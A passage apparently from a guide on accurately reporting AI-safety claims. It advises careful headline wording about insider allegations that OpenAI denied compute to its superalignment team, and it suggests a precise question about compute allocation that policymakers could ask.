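| There is no testable pledge | "Brundage, who advised OpenAI on AGI readiness, wrote that no frontier lab was ready." | "Companies have not promised a measurable standard of readiness. We should set one." |

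Headlines need the same care, since many people read nothing else. "OpenAI starved safety team of chips, insiders say" is short enough to print and goes no further than the sources support. "OpenAI broke safety promise" is shorter, but it omits that the allegation comes from insiders and that what the company promised is disputed.

Policymakers can also ask a question that is harder to avoid than the one in the letter from Senator Schatz's office: "What percentage of the compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023 has gone to superintelligence alignment research in each quarter since, and which teams used it?"
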